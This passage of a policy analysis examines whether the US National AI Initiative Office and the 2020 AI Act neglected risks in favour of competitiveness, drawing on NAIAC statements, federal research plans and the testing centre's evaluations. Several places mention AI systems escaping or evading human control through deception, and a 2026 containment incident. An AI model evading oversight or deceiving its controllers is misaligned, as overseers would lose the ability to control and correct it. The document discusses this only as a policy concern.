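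The text of the 2020 Act can settle the claim about purpose, and published plans and reports provide evidence about the conclusion. The claim about how a small staff behaves is the hardest to check because no record of how the Office's staff spent their time appears to be public.

"Neglect" can also refer to either of two kinds of risk. Some people worry about catastrophes, such as an AI system that helps terrorists make a biological weapon or escapes human control. Others worry about harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination by software that screens job applicants. A government could work hard on either kind of risk while neglecting the other.

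### How close outside critics came

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, came close to arguing that the focus on competitiveness neglected risks from advanced AI. In the group's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), its director, Thomas Larsen, told the advisory committee (NAIAC) that AI had a significant chance of posing major threats to national security within three to ten years. He asked for a new federal office that could license the most capable models and pause dangerous projects.

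But Larsen did not accuse the Office or the Act of neglect. Larsen warned that AI competition in general could become a "race to the bottom", in which each competitor spends less on safety to get ahead. Larsen's call for a new regulator does imply that no existing body was doing the job, which is a criticism of the wider government. A single comment doesn't show what other critics thought.

When the Office opened, some of the most prominent outside pressure was for more emphasis on US leadership. *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson, 2021) reported that the National Security Commission on AI wanted Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The Initiative's goal for 2021 was a little over $1 billion.

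### What Congress wrote

The claim about purpose is literally true. The first of the Initiative's four purposes in the U.S. Code is to "ensure continued United States leadership" in AI research and development. The others, in order, are to lead the world in developing and using "trustworthy" AI, prepare the workforce, and coordinate research across agencies. Congress did not rank the four, so the order carries little legal weight. Still, Congress presented even trustworthy AI as an area in which to lead the world. It also left "trustworthy" out of the Act's definitions, so an official could take the word to mean safe from catastrophe or only accurate enough to process loan applications.

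Congress also asked for work on risk. The Interagency Committee's strategic plan must cover seven subjects, including research on ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security and bias issues. Two of the advisory committee's thirteen topics concern US competitiveness or leadership. Another is whether the Initiative deals adequately with safety and security, and another is the state of the science, including "progress toward artificial general intelligence" (AGI), or AI that could match people at almost any task.

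The AGI clause is the best evidence that Congress was thinking about much more capable systems in 2020. But it requires advice only on progress, not on danger, and that advice comes from outside advisers whom the Office only has to support.

Most of the money was for research. By Peterson's figures, planned funding under the Act for fiscal year 2025 was $1.06 billion for the National Science Foundation, $262 million for the Energy Department and $93 million for NIST, whose work was to focus on standards and reducing risks. NIST's share is about 7 percent of the three agencies' total. That share understates the planned spending on safety, because any research institute devoted to one sector, such as health or energy, also had to study the safety and ethics of AI in that sector.

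The claim about staff is the weakest part of the argument. The Office's four duties do not include promoting American leadership or examining dangerous models. A small staff that kept to those duties would mostly have worked on whatever the committees were working on. If the Office did little about advanced AI, its narrow job is enough to explain why, even without a focus on competitiveness.

### What the government published

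The main evidence on whether the focus on competitiveness neglected risks from advanced AI is the research plan that the Select Committee released in May 2023, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*. The plan begins by arguing that to seize AI's opportunities, "the Nation must first work to manage its risks". One of its nine strategies covers safety and security, including "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". The plan also describes specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet its numerical targets without doing the task that people wanted done. It says that such long-term risks are hard to quantify and need more research.

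This refutes the claim that the Initiative's planners ignored advanced AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they did anything about it. The discussion of long-term risks is one short paragraph that doesn't assign the research to any agency or provide money for it.

The Office also deserves little credit or blame for that paragraph. The plan lists 27 writers, including ten from NIST and none from the Office or OSTP, though someone on loan to either might be listed under their home agency.

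The best textual evidence for this criticism dates from April 2025. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 plan so that the United States could become the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. The notice suggests a dozen kinds of research, including work on security, reliability and robustness, but does not use the word "safety". However, it only sought ideas for a plan, and it came from the coordination office for federal computing research, acting for OSTP. It therefore reflects on OSTP and the wider government more than on the National AI Initiative Office.

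The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which OSTP led, gave more attention to risks from advanced AI. According to the House Science Committee, it recommended prioritizing research on understanding how AI systems work (interpretability), keeping them under human control, and making them robust against attack. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the intention to include these subjects in the next research plan, but also wanted research on subjects that industry neglects, such as how multiple AI agents interact.

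That research plan does not seem to have appeared. The House Science Committee still described it as a recommendation in January 2026, and the Act's three-year deadline for updates passed in May 2026 at the latest. The Interagency Committee is responsible for the missing update. The 2023 plan, with its paragraph on existential risk, remains the latest on record.

In August 2026, OSTP published a broader strategy, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which treats leadership in science and technology as a national security objective in itself. Yet its list of 12 important fields within AI includes interpretability and control, as well as adversarial robustness, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026). OSTP saw no conflict between seeking leadership and studying how to control AI, though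 a field's inclusion on the list does not show how much research will be funded.

### Catastrophic risks and present harms

The advisory committee did consider catastrophic risk. Its working group on the future of AI held a hearing in August 2023, for which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio submitted a statement. *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023) described risks ranging from bias and discrimination to misuse that could threaten democracy and national security within one to three years.

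Two months later, NAIAC published four findings from the hearing, one of them on catastrophic risk. *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) also named superintelligent AI acting against human values as a possible long-term danger. The committee passed on experts' suggestions, including licences for certain AI systems and "kill switches" for rogue ones. It said that experts disagreed about how likely the long-term risks were and when they might arrive, but it gave no estimate of progress towards AGI, which Congress had asked it to follow.

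The same month, NAIAC issued a two-sentence statement, *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023). It said that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out consideration of AI's opportunities.

The statement is some evidence that the Office's official advisers did not want advanced AI to dominate the agenda. But their first reason was concern for people whom AI already harms, which has little to do with international competition. Only the sentence about opportunities resembles the competitiveness framing, and even that refers to benefits for society. The committee also did not tell anyone to ignore existential risk. In a later summary of its work, NAIAC listed only two formal statements. The other one strongly supported President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which covered models that could help people make weapons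 or could evade human control through deception.

NAIAC's *AI Safety* (May 2024) recommended that the government's new AI Safety Institute address both near-term and long-term risks, and cover simple automated decisions as well as the most advanced models. It also described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative", citing two academic witnesses. That judgement now looks dated. By August 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted Congress to add rules on containing AI models to a bill called the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

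The complaint about present harms has less support in the 2020 Act, which is much more specific about these harms than about catastrophe. Congress named bias as a research subject, told the Office to reach out to civil rights groups, and required an advisory subcommittee on law enforcement to look at bias and facial recognition.

However, the complaint has grown stronger since 2025 as a criticism of the wider government. The AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. It also called for more testing of whether advanced models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An administration that openly wanted to win a race thus gave more attention to some catastrophic risks and less to discrimination. This fits poorly with the view that competitiveness mainly crowds out concern about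 advanced AI.

### Replies to the charge

In the Office's defence, Congress created it to coordinate research and gave the work on risk to NIST. NIST published its risk framework in January 2023, less than a month after the deadline. This is a good defence of the Office but only a partial defence of the Act. NIST's framework is voluntary, and advising organisations on managing risk does not replace having government experts test the most capable models.

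Another reply is that the Act predates today's systems. It became law almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it would be unfair to expect Congress to have designed a testing programme for models that did not exist. But Congress had heard of AGI, and it told the advisory committee to consider whether the Initiative needed updating, so the Act's age had become a poor excuse by 2026.

Supporters of American leadership would reject the idea that it competes with safety. In his 2023 order, Biden wrote that effective leadership also means "pioneering those systems and safeguards needed to deploy technology responsibly". In *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the Trump White House argues instead that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. A country that sets those standards could use its position to sell its products without making anyone safer.

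Larsen's warning about a race to the bottom is the natural answer to both presidents. But Larsen also wanted export controls to stop uncooperative countries from building advanced AI, and these work only while the United States and its allies control the best chips, so even a group that wanted to halt dangerous projects was relying on an American lead. The disagreement is over whether the government would use its lead to require safeguards, which the Office has no power to do.

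### Where the testing went

Federal testing of advanced AI developed outside the Office. NIST launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, 34 months after the 2020 Act became law, to help carry out Biden's order. The delay and the need for a presidential order are fair evidence that the Act had left a gap.

When Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, he gave it six tasks, according to the House Science Committee. Besides serving as industry's main contact, the centre was to:

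- evaluate AI capabilities and risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons
- lead evaluations of American and adversaries' AI systems
- work with other agencies on evaluations and the methods for them
- make voluntary agreements with AI companies
- help NIST write guidelines and "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

The centre is therefore responsible for both competitiveness and the testing of dangerous capabilities. Lutnick's examples of risk all concern what people might do with AI, not loss of human control, although the AI Action Plan did ask the centre to prioritise research on control. None of the six tasks mentions discrimination or other harms to society, which the advisory committee had wanted the institute to cover.

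According to NIST (2026), the centre has tested AI systems for general abilities such as software engineering, for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and for how well AI agents resist attacks. NIST also described rapid evaluations of leading Chinese models.

Competitiveness may affect which evaluations the public sees. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) cited published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. The centre that ran these evaluations also tests American models, and it may keep those results private to protect companies that cooperate voluntarily. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the evaluations.

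The House Science Committee's bill to put the centre into law would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call. The centre's name has not included "safety" since 2025, but that is weak evidence of neglect because the centre still tests for weapons risks.

The broader draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan adds provisions on the safety of the most advanced models. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). It could strengthen federal work on advanced AI while weakening state protections against present harms, depending on which state laws it covers.

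The centre's budget is a better guide to Congress's priorities than its name. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the centre up to $10 million, about 1 percent of what the 2020 Act had authorised for the National Science Foundation's AI work in fiscal year 2025. Obernolte, who sponsored the House committee's bill, called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.
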